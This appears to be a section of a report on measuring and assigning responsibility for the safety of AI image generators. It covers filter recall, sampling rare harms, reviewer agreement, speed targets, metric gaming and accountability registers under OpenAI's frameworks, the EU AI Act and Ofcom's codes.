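| Harm | Unsafe output rate | Requests ending in a violating output shown ÷ all requests in the test |
| Harm | Prevalence | Violating outputs in real use ÷ all outputs in real use |
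| Reviewers | Overturn rate | Decisions changed on second review ÷ decisions reviewed twice |
| Reviewers | Agreement (kappa) | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) |
| Reviewers | Missed planted cases | Planted violations passed ÷ planted violations shown |
| Speed | Time to detect | First alert − first display |
| Speed | Time to decide | Decision − first alert |
| Speed | Time to contain | Containment − decision |

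Precision and the wrongful blocking rate both reflect false alarms, but they can give very different impressions. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 24 of the 980 harmless ones. If the company blocked everything flagged, its wrongful blocking rate would be a tolerable-sounding 2.4%, but its precision would be only 40%, because 24 of the 40 blocked images would be harmless. A rate of 2.4% applied to 3 billion images a week amounts to 72 million images.

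A company should never report recall without a measure of wrongful blocking, because a filter that blocked every request would have perfect recall.

### OpenAI's results for Images 2.0

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to make it break the company's policy. It then worked out how many of the violating images each layer of filters would have caught, in both the standard mode and the slower thinking mode.

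| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In standard mode, the two layers together caught 658 of the 685 violating images, a recall of 96.1%. The other 27 would have reached the user. OpenAI's safe output figure is higher, at 99.1%, because it is a share of all 3,112 images, including the 2,427 that didn't break the policy.

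The filters did worse in thinking mode. They caught 406 of 464 violating images, or 87.5%, and missed about one in eight instead of one in 25. Yet 99.2% of the images still ended safe, because the model produced far fewer violating images in the first place. The two figures fit together like this:

unsafe output rate = share of images that violate × (1 − recall)

This gives 0.87% for standard mode (0.220 × 0.0394) and 0.84% for thinking mode (0.0668 × 0.125). OpenAI attributes thinking mode's smaller share of violating images to training that model to answer a bad request with a safe picture.

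It doesn't explain why recall fell. One plausible reason is that the model had already turned the most obvious requests into harmless pictures, leaving the filters with subtler ones. The prompt layer's recall fell most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The lower recall would matter if users found a wording that got round the training, because thinking mode might then produce violating images as often as standard mode does. With a recall of 87.5%, about 2.7% of all images would be violations that the filters missed, three times the rate OpenAI measured. A company that published only the 99.2% figure would not show how much depends on the training.

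The number of images a layer catches can also overstate how much it adds. The prompt layer caught 529 violating images in standard mode, but the image layer caught 469 of those too, so switching off the prompt layer would let through only 60 more. The layers also share some weaknesses. 27 images got past both, compared with the roughly 20 (12.7% × 22.8% of 685) expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

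An average rate for single attempts can also mislead because users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, a user would have about an 11% chance of getting at least one violating picture in 13 attempts, and a 58% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because some prompts will fail every time and a user who finds one that works can repeat it. A developer could measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly by giving testers an hour each and counting how many get a violating picture.

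### What the test leaves out

OpenAI used an automated grader, run with high reasoning effort, to decide which images broke the policy, and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. Repeating the judgement reduces random mistakes, but if the grader can't detect what makes a picture humiliating, it may well misjudge that picture all ten times.

Small errors by the grader can have a large effect on the result. The grader judged 2,427 images in standard mode harmless. If it was wrong about 1% of them, or 24 images, and the filters also missed those, the number of violating images that got through would rise from 27 to 51, and the unsafe output rate from 0.87% to 1.64%.

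People can quickly check whether the grader has labeled violations as harmless. If a reviewer who hadn't seen the grader's verdicts looked at 300 randomly chosen images from the harmless pile and found no violations, she could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the images in that pile were violations. At ten seconds an image, this would take her 50 minutes. She should also check a sample of the violating pile, because wrong labels there distort recall.

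The prompts are also unlike ordinary requests, and OpenAI warns that the results don't represent real traffic. Of the 3 billion images made each week, the number that break the rules could be much lower than the 26 million implied by the 0.87% rate on these prompts, since most people aren't trying to make violating pictures.

OpenAI gives no wrongful blocking rate for Images 2.0, and its card for Images 2.5 doesn't either. Neither test could have measured this rate for ordinary users. To measure it, a company needs harmless requests that resemble violating ones, such as the charity's breast-examination drawing or the mother's beach photograph. It also needs a random sample of the requests it blocked in real use.

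When the system refuses a request before generation, a reviewer has no picture to judge. The reviewer can judge the wording of the request, or staff can run it in a closed test system and look at the result. The test is more informative, but it isn't suitable for requests that might produce CSAM unless the law permits such testing.

The table also covers only the automated layers, so it can't show whether human reviewers would have caught any of the 27 images that got through.

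### Comparing one version with the next

When OpenAI retested Images 2.0 as a baseline for its successor, the unsafe output rate was 1.64%, almost twice the 0.87% calculated from the earlier card. The match with the grader example above is a coincidence, but that example shows how small a change could produce such a gap. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the prompts, the grader, the filters or how the company defined a violation, so figures from one card aren't comparable with figures from the other.

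The comparison within the newer test is fairer because OpenAI gave the same prompts to Images 2.0 and to the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst had an unsafe output rate of 1.09% and Flare 1.41%. Sunburst's rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits comparisons of two models on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts on which the models' outcomes differed and checks whether they favour one model. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of prompts, but suppose there were 3,100. Images 2.0 would then have shown about 51 violating pictures and Sunburst about 34. If five prompts led both models to show violating pictures, 46 did so only with Images 2.0 and 29 only with Sunburst. Even if the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time,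 just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

Sunburst may well be safer, but this test was too small to show it. Results for single categories are even weaker evidence. In extremism, the failure rate fell from 2.56% to zero, which is consistent with Images 2.0 failing one prompt out of 39 and Sunburst failing none.

The one significant change was that the share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share that ended in a block fell from 23.1% to 21.9% and 19.2%. OpenAI's table marks a higher share of blocks as better. Here the share fell mainly because the models produced safe pictures more often, so a manager with a target for blocked images would have seen this improvement as a failure.

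OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026. According to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI tested the new models with 3,077 difficult prompts, and 1.72% of Sunburst's outputs and 2.14% of Flare's were violations that the safeguards didn't stop. Those rates correspond to about 53 and 66 outputs. OpenAI compared the new models directly with their predecessors and found no significant overall difference, although 1.72% looks like a rise of more than half from the previous Sunburst's 1.09%.

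Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs. Arab 48 reports that, according to OpenAI, the movement or order of the frames can create a violation even when each frame is acceptable. A test that labels frames one at a time would count such a GIF as harmless and overstate the filter's recall. Some of OpenAI's limits are stricter for GIFs than for still pictures, but the company acknowledges that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

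Comparing companies is even harder. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives safe rates of 52% for Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. OpenAI's 99% is far higher, but it comes from a test with different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's generator is safer.

The same evaluation found that Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a prompt to make the picture safer, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through. What Seedream lets through tends to be highly toxic. Two generators with the same unsafe output rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm, so a company should also record how serious each violation is.

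### Rare harms and small samples

To estimate the prevalence of violations, a company has to look at the outputs real users receive. Having people check a random sample works badly when violations are rare.

If a reviewer spends about a week checking 10,000 random images and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence. This is the same arithmetic as for the release test. At that rate, the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in September would include 900,000 that violate the rules. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) gives the company's newer figure of 4 billion, which would raise the number to 1.2 million.

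To bring the limit down to one in a million, reviewers would have to check 3 million images without finding a violation, which would take one person about 278 weeks. Even then, the company could be showing users 4,000 violating images a week.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every violation. If she catches only 80% of them, a sample of 10,000 in which she finds none could still come from a violation rate as high as 0.0375%, or about 1.1 million images among 3 billion. Wrongly marking harmless images can be worse. If one image in 10,000 breaks the rules and she wrongly marks one harmless image in 1,000, she will mark about ten harmless images for every real violation. A second reviewer should therefore check everything she marks, which takes a few minutes and removes most of the false alarms.

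The estimate is also imprecise when the sample contains only a few violations. The smaller developer described earlier checks a random sample of 18,000 of the 10 million images its users make each week. If it finds two violations, the 95% range runs from about 130 to 4,000 violating images that week. Over twelve weeks, it might check 216,000 images and find 24 violations, which narrows the range to roughly 700 to 1,650 a week. But a twelve-week average is slow to show a sudden rise in violations, such as after an update breaks a filter.

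The developer can get a better estimate by checking a larger share of the images that its classifier rates as suspicious. Suppose 1% of the images users receive, or 100,000 a week, have scores just below the blocking threshold. Reviewers check 9,000 of these and find 90 violations, so the group probably contains about 1,000. They also check 9,000 of the remaining 9.9 million images and find none, but there could still be up to 3,300 violations in that group.

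The developer now has a good estimate of the harm its classifier partly recognises, but a poor one of the harm it misses entirely. It should keep most of its sample in the larger group, even though reviewers will find the work dull and usually have nothing to report.

Random samples are close to useless for the rarest and gravest harms. A company that finds no CSAM in a sample shouldn't report this as proof that there was none. Complaints, hash matches and searches by testers will find more cases, but none of these shows how common such harms are.

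### Measuring the reviewers

Reviewers are both a safeguard and the source of many of the numbers above, so a company has to measure their mistakes too.

Companies often have an overturn rate already, because they handle appeals. Suppose reviewers block 10,000 pictures in a month, 200 users appeal, and the company reverses 60 of the decisions. The overturn rate is 30%, but this doesn't mean 30% of the 10,000 decisions were wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, while others with an equally good case don't appeal.

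A better method is to give a random sample of decisions to a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict. The sample should include pictures that the first reviewer allowed, since few people appeal those. If the second reviewer sees the verdict, a low overturn rate may mean only that she didn't want to contradict a colleague.

Simple agreement between reviewers is almost always high when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 1,000 images and mark 20 as violations. If only five of the images they marked are the same, each reviewer has passed 15 that the other marked, but they still agree on 970 images, or 97%.

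Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two reviewers each marked 2% of the images at random, they would agree 96.08% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). If they actually agree 97% of the time, their kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. A low kappa often means the rule is unclear, and retraining the reviewers won't help much if the policy doesn't define what counts as sexual.

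High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. A company can detect shared mistakes with planted cases, which are examples with known answers added to the review queue without telling the reviewers. These should include harmless images, or a reviewer who blocks everything will get a perfect score. Several careful people need to label each image, because a wrong label penalises reviewers who judge the image correctly.

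One reviewer's result is usually too uncertain to justify a penalty. If she misses five of 50 planted violations, her measured miss rate is 10%, but her true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. If a team of 20 misses 100 of 1,000, the range is about 8% to 12%, which is precise enough for a manager to act on.

None of these measures shows whether review adds anything to the filters. For that, the company can borrow OpenAI's method of counting what one layer catches after another has missed it:

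reviewers' added recall = violations caught only by people ÷ all violations

If reviewers had caught nine of the 27 violating images that got past both filters of Images 2.0, they would have raised recall by only 1.3 percentage points (9 ÷ 685) but cut the number of violating images shown by a third. The company could measure reviewers' actual effect by sending a test set through the whole system, including the rules that decide what reviewers see.

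### Speed and quality

Suppose the man who undressed his colleague's photograph receives the picture at 9 a.m. on Monday. She learns of it and complains at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. A reviewer decides at 3 p.m. that day that the picture breaks the rules, and by 5 p.m. the company has closed his account, removed the hosted copy and blocked further uploads of the file. The time to detect is 48 hours, the time to decide is six and the time to contain is two. If the company measured only its time to decide, it would report six hours, although it didn't contain the picture until 56 hours after he received it.

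Containment here covers only what the company controls. The average time to detect also leaves out every picture that nobody has detected. If the company improves its searches and finds 50 pictures from last year, the average will rise even though the company is detecting more. It should report how many cases it found alongside how long it took to find them.

In May 2026, the social network X agreed with the UK regulator to review suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and to assess at least 85% of it within 48 hours. Both targets cover content that users report through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content. They measure the speed of review, which can diverge from its quality. The targets apply to users' posts rather than a generator's outputs, but a developer that handles complaints about pictures could easily adopt similar ones.

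In October, the regulator Ofcom announced that X's first quarterly report showed X had reviewed posts within the agreed times, with some apparent improvement in average speed. Ofcom still had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X took down illegal hate and terror content. Ofcom's update gives no removal or error rates, so it doesn't show how many decisions X got wrong.

Even as measures of speed, these two targets allow long delays. If a company reviews 85 of 100 reports in ten hours each and the other 15 in 100 hours each, the average is 23.5 hours and 85% meet the 48-hour limit. The company has kept both commitments, but 15 people have waited more than four days. A limit on the slowest cases, together with the removal and overturn rates, would show much more clearly how well oversight works.

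### A working set of measures

A company doesn't need dozens of measures. The following might be enough for the smaller developer with 20 reviewers. The thresholds are invented, and a company should set its own before it sees the results.

| Measure | Owner | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for sexual images of real people, with labels checked by people | Head of filter engineering | Below 95% | Hold back the filter update |
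| Wrongful blocking in 1,000 harmless but difficult requests | Product manager | Above 5% | Adjust the filter or send that category to reviewers |
| Violations in the weekly random sample of 18,000 | Head of safety | Five or more | Investigate within one working day |
| Planted violations missed by the whole team | Review manager | Above 10% in a month | Shorten sessions or change what reviewers see |
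| Kappa between independent reviewers | Policy lead | Below 0.6 | Rewrite the rule and test it again |
| Reviewers' added recall | Head of safety | No clear gain after three months | Stop counting review as a safeguard in release decisions |
| Time from complaint to containment for intimate images | Operations manager | More than 5% take over 24 hours | Move reviewers from images with uncertain scores |

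A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more problems. The weekly sample normally contains about two violations. If nothing has changed, it will contain five or more by chance about once every 19 weeks. If the true rate triples, a threshold of five will detect it in about seven weeks out of ten. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the false alarms to about one every four years, but detects a tripled rate in only four weeks out of ten. An investigation takes perhaps a day of somebody's time, so five seems the better choice. Switching off a feature is more disruptive and needs a separate threshold.

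Different people are responsible for recall and wrongful blocking because the head of filter engineering can raise recall by blocking more, which will worsen the product manager's figure for wrongful blocking. They have to measure the same version of the filter over the same period, or each could report a good result from a different week.

### How people game a target

Once a bonus or a regulator's approval depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the work. Even an honest reviewer under pressure to clear cases will start with the easy ones.

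An engineer can raise a filter's recall by adding easy violations to the test set. Ten thousand obvious nudes would far outnumber the few hundred disguised requests that the filter misses. The engineer could also narrow the definition of a violation, so that a picture of a colleague in underwear no longer counts. To prevent this, somebody outside the engineer's team should keep part of the test set secret, report results by category and rerun old versions whenever the definition changes.

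Reviewers can learn to recognise planted cases, especially if the same images keep returning or never have a user's history attached. They will then do well on those cases while handling the rest carelessly. The company therefore has to draw new planted cases from recent real ones and make them look like ordinary work. A review manager can also raise kappa by letting reviewers discuss a case or see the filter's score before they decide, so the company should calculate kappa only from decisions that reviewers made independently.

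Measured prevalence depends on which images can enter the sample. If staff draw the sample after moderators have removed the worst images, or leave out traffic from other companies' apps, the result will look better than what users saw. A company can produce a low overturn rate just as easily by hiding the appeal form.

Speed is perhaps the easiest measure to game. A reviewer can reject every complaint in ten seconds, or ask the complainant for more information and restart the clock when she replies. With a target such as 85% within 48 hours, a case that has already missed the deadline can't hurt the figure any further, so a manager who cares only about the target will deal with new cases first and leave the old one waiting. An average time, like the one in X's other commitment, keeps rising while the old case waits, though many quick rejections can offset the rise.

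Outside checks make it harder for a company's figures to mislead. Ofcom plans to compare X's figures with its own tests. A developer could similarly pay an outside firm to make pictures of consenting adults, complain about them through the public form as a depicted person would, and record how long the developer took to respond and whether it decided correctly.

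## Who is answerable for each decision?

If an outside test shows that a developer took a week to remove a nude picture of someone who never agreed to it, the company may struggle to work out who should explain the delay. The reviewer followed a rule that the policy team had written for an earlier version of the model. The engineers set the filter to match that rule, and the product manager launched the feature because no other team had objected. Each of them can truthfully say that the picture stayed up because of something someone else did.

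Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this "the problem of many hands", a term from a 1996 article by Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly answer for what an AI system did. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) argues that a company can avoid one only if at least one person has both decisive control over the result and an informed understanding of it. In a generator, control and understanding often belong to different people. The reviewer sees the picture but has to rely on an engineer, who never sees it, to change the filter.

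### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on whoever was nearest when the system failed, even if they had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame in this way protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much water remained. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But managers had known for weeks about the blockages that set it off and had kept the reactor running.

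In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's account of aircraft autopilots is closer to a content reviewer's situation. Under the American certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A developer could make the same mistake by counting its filter as successful whenever the filter sends a doubtful picture to a reviewer. Every violation the reviewer then passed would count as her error, even if a manager gave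 her ten seconds per picture and nobody showed her the original photograph.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. A company that has just had to withdraw a feature should therefore be slow to blame anyone, because the first person blamed will probably be whoever handled the case last.

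Elish studied a few well-known accidents and focused more on how the public, mostly in the United States, perceived blame than on what courts decide. Her cases can't show how often moral crumple zones occur, but they show how one can form without anyone planning it, which is why she distinguishes the idea from ordinary scapegoating.

A user who asks a generator for a nude picture of his colleague deserves blame. He chose what to ask for, so he isn't a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over. But the developer still has to answer for why the product made the picture.

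### Five roles

Mao and colleagues propose a way to find responsibility gaps before a system is in use. They sort the people around it by their authority and by what they do:

| Role | Authority | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operational | Controls generation directly |
| Maintainer | Operational | Adjusts and corrects the system after it has produced something |
| Reviewer | Supervisory | Approves or rejects results |
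| Coordinator | Supervisory | Watches the whole process and keeps the others informed |
| Auditor | Audit | Checks afterwards whether people followed the rules and kept records |

They exclude some combinations. An auditor, for instance, can't also control the system, because she would be checking her own work.

The next step is to describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. A popular image generator scores low on both, since most pictures go out without anyone's approval and nobody can see why the model drew what it did. For this kind of system, Mao and colleagues list a typical gap for each role. The operator answers for results she never saw. The reviewer formally approves results she has no authority to change. The maintainer acts only after the harm, so preventing it is nobody's job. Several people share the coordinator's responsibility,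 but none of them accepts it. The auditor comes in too late to do anything but justify what happened.

Mao and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose AI system suggests changes to contracts. A paralegal has to approve the changes but can't see the reasons for them. They would require the paralegal to check the evidence for each change before approving it, and the software to display that evidence. Similarly, a company that tells an image reviewer to compare an edited picture with the original has to show her the original.

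The evidence for the method is thin. Mao and colleagues tried it on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, who wrote oversight requirements for two medical documentation systems. The participants generally preferred it to a standard method, but the questionnaire asked how far they agreed that the new one was better, which may have encouraged them to favor it. Two independent experts gave the documents written with the new method higher average marks on six of seven measures. Nobody has tried the method in a real company, and the study didn't test whether assigning roles prevents harm. It is still useful as a checklist, because a company using it has to consider what each person is able to do.

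### Owners for an image-editing feature

A company that lets users edit photographs of people might assign responsibility for its decisions like this. The job titles are examples, and the company's register would give each person's name and telephone number.

| Decision | Owner | Deputy | Role | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the training data | Head of data | Dataset manager | Reviewer | Reject a source and order retraining |
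| Sign the release | Head of safety | Deputy head of safety | Reviewer | Refuse, unless the chief executive overrules her in writing |
| Set filter thresholds | Policy lead | Senior policy analyst | Maintainer | Change the live settings the same day |
| Decide severe cases | Review manager | Senior reviewer on shift | Reviewer | See the upload and the user's history, and suspend the account |
| Switch the feature off | Duty incident manager | Next person on the rota | Operator | Act at once without asking permission |
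| Assign cases that nobody has claimed | Operations manager | Deputy operations manager | Coordinator | Give any case to an owner and set a deadline |
| Audit all of these | Head of internal audit | Partner at an outside audit firm | Auditor | Read every log and report to the board |

Each decision has one owner because two people with the same job can each assume that the other has done it. The deputy acts only when the owner is away, and needs the same powers. A register should also record refusals. Otherwise a product manager whose launch was refused by the head of safety could wait until she goes on holiday and then ask her deputy, who may not know about the refusal.

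Unlike some decisions, switching off a feature can't wait until Monday, so an incident manager must always be on duty. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays. The duty incident manager therefore changes during the week, and the register should always show who currently holds the role.

A small company may have to give one person several of these jobs. For instance, the head of safety could also set thresholds. But the auditor shouldn't be answerable for any other decision in the table.

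Suppose users complain that the filter keeps blocking holiday photographs, so the policy lead raises the threshold for sexual content. The next day, the man gets his picture of his colleague in underwear. No reviewer saw it because it scored just below the new threshold. If the company keeps a register, it can check the log to see who changed the threshold, when and why, and the policy lead has to explain whether anyone tested the new setting on pictures of real people. Otherwise, the company might discipline the reviewer on duty.

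She may have a good explanation. Perhaps the test set contained no similar picture, in which case the company should improve the test. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose that the company record the threshold setting and its reasons for choosing it.

Their review also warns that companies keep changing systems after release, so the version a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A register therefore needs dates and version numbers, so that if the policy lead leaves in March, the company can still find out who was responsible for the threshold in February.

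### What companies publish about their review bodies

OpenAI has published a fairly clear chain of decisions for its most dangerous models. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but it can't refuse a release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and can refuse a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decision and can delay a launch until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, it named the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and three other members.

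Most harm from synthetic media falls outside this chain. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-generated nude picture of a colleague can be devastating for her but falls far below that threshold.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold for harm than the first document, and includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, which could involve fake videos. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit this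 risk better than testing beforehand.

An image generator can have two lines of responsibility. OpenAI chose the biological safeguards for Images 2.0 under its Preparedness Framework. For ordinary abuse, OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor the products and take action against users. These teams have power over what people can make, but the public can't ask them why they chose a threshold. A person depicted in an image could more easily question a rule if the company told her which senior manager is responsible for it.

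OpenAI's incident plan has a wider scope than its release chain. Under the governance framework, the plan covers many types of safety incident, which OpenAI may learn about from employees, users' complaints, regulators or the press. Response teams then look for the cause and contain the problem. A wave of intimate images could plausibly trigger this plan even though no single picture would concern the Safety Advisory Group.

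These arrangements may be changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. Goryachev, a blogger relaying a Financial Times report from the same month, writes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and spread the work among senior staff in other groups. If so, the specialists may still do the same tests, but each test now needs someone responsible for it in its new group. Otherwise, the company could create the gap that Mao and colleagues associate with shared responsibility.

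Other large developers of media generators have described broader remits. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews its research and projects, which would include image and video models, against Google's AI principles. The company says the council mainly advises research and product teams. A separate council considers the risks of much more powerful future systems.

Microsoft staff must report a planned system to the company's Office of Responsible AI for a "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A tool that can undress people in photographs should qualify because of the psychological injury alone. The reviewers can set conditions, and Microsoft has declined some projects after such reviews.

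At Adobe, product teams assess the possible effects of each new AI feature, and an ethics review board examines the features with the greatest potential for harm. This process covers Firefly, the company's image generator. Adobe presents it as a check before release, though it is less clear who makes the final decision if the board and the product team disagree.

For a depicted person, Microsoft's and Adobe's procedures look more relevant than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because those procedures can cover harm to one individual. But it is clearer at OpenAI who advises and who decides. A good arrangement would combine a body that considers ordinary abuse with a named person who can say no.

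### When several companies are involved

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one company builds the generator and another offers it to users. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish developers and deployers from integrators, who build prompts, tools and screens on top of a language model. A photo app's own engineers might be the integrators. If they add a hidden instruction such as "make every outfit more daring", the model's developer may not know why its filters are suddenly being triggered more often.

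When a user of an app built on OpenAI's API tries to generate or upload child abuse material, OpenAI gives the app's owner the first chance to respond. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company notifies the owner, who then has an opportunity to ban the user. If the owner repeatedly fails to deal with such behaviour, OpenAI bans the owner.

This division makes sense because the app knows its users and OpenAI may see only an identifier for each of them. The owner also has a strong reason to act, because a ban would cut the app off from its generator. But OpenAI's announcement sets no deadline and doesn't specify how many incidents make a persistent pattern, so an owner who takes three weeks to ban someone might be within the rules. For abuse this serious, OpenAI should also be ready to block the user's identifier while it waits for the owner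 to reply.

The same reasoning applies to the colleague's picture. If the man made it with a photo app, she will probably complain to the app company, whose staff can close his account but can't fix the filter he got past. The company's contract with the model's developer could therefore require each of them to name a contact who answers at any hour. The developer would be responsible for the model's filters and would tell the app company before changing them. The app company would be responsible for its users' accounts and its complaint form, and would have, say, one working day to send the developer any picture the filters missed. The app's product director, who answers to the regulator for the feature, would be able to switch it off without asking the developer.

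Companies may disagree about which role they hold. In a letter to a US senator about intimate images, OpenAI wrote that it "is not a social media platform", and that developers of generative AI have their own tools for dealing with abuse. That is a fair description of an image model's developer, but OpenAI also had a platform's responsibilities while it ran the Sora app, which had a social feed. When users of xAI's Grok undressed people in photographs, the generator and the social network that carried the pictures had the same owner, so the owner could not blame an outside company for either role.

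Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, news organisations and charities, has a framework that divides responsibility for synthetic media among those who build the tools, those who create the media and those who distribute it. Leibowicz (2025), who helped develop the framework, describes it in *Regulating Reality* as voluntary guidance on transparency, consent, and responsible and harmful uses.

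The framework is useful because it gives duties to the creator as well as the companies. When an advertising agency clones an actor's voice, for example, the agency is best placed to ask for his consent, the voice company can require proof of it, and the radio station that airs the ad can tell listeners that the voice is synthetic.

A voluntary framework has little effect on people who ignore its guidance for creators, as the man with the photograph will. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok are among the 18 institutions that took part in the framework or in an earlier Partnership on AI project on detecting deepfakes. Leibowicz acknowledges that some people have criticised the organisation's closeness to industry. A company that supports the framework still has to decide which of its staff will carry out each duty.

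### Laws on named people

The European Union's AI Act almost requires a table like the one above, but only for AI it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people.

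Most image, audio and video generators aren't high-risk under the Act. The category covers listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as AI in certain regulated products. A general-purpose picture generator is in neither group, even if its users do serious harm with it. But the list also includes AI intended to influence how people vote, so a generator sold for making persuasive campaign videos could well be high-risk.

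These duties don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union postponed them in the same amendments that introduced its bans on intimate images and child abuse material. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new bans do cover ordinary generators, but they place the duty on the company and don't require it to name a responsible employee.

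Under Ofcom's codes on illegal content, in force in the UK since March 2025, each service covered should name a person accountable to its most senior governing body for dealing with illegal content and complaints. Large services, and those with several kinds of serious risk, should also write down each senior manager's responsibilities. The codes aren't strictly binding, because a company may meet its legal duties in another way. But following them counts as complying with those duties, which gives most companies a good reason to do so.

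When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for ensuring that it answers. If the company doesn't answer and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that it did, the manager may be committing an offence. This makes the manager answerable for a task they can control. These rules, like the duty to assess risks before changing a product, do not always cover standalone generators.

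In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance for companies. NIST suggests that companies reconsider who does what as a system moves from testing to moderation and incident response, and that they record oversight roles in an inventory of their AI systems. It also suggests checking that the people who respond to incidents keep up their skills, protecting whistleblowers, and giving users a way to seek redress. The guidance applies to media generators, since its list of risks includes intimate images and child abuse material.

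A company could follow all of this without naming anybody, since an inventory could simply list "content moderation team". *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a commentary on the profile, recommends a stricter approach, in which a map of roles shows who owns each stage, what evidence each person must hand to the next, and who has authority when a serious problem appears. Handovers deserve this attention because the product manager at the start assumed during one that silence meant approval.

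### Does naming people create scapegoats?

A register is dangerous because it supplies a list of people to blame. When a newspaper finds an intimate image that the company failed to stop, the chief executive can dismiss the review manager, announce that the problem is solved and leave the filter as it was. Elish's cases make this worry more serious, because the people blamed in them had the formal job of preventing the accident.

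Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes an industry panel on the work of people who check AI output. Organisations want a reviewer who is responsible for the result and has authority to overturn it, but reviewers can face great pressure as companies try to work faster with fewer people. The panel was held for business students, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

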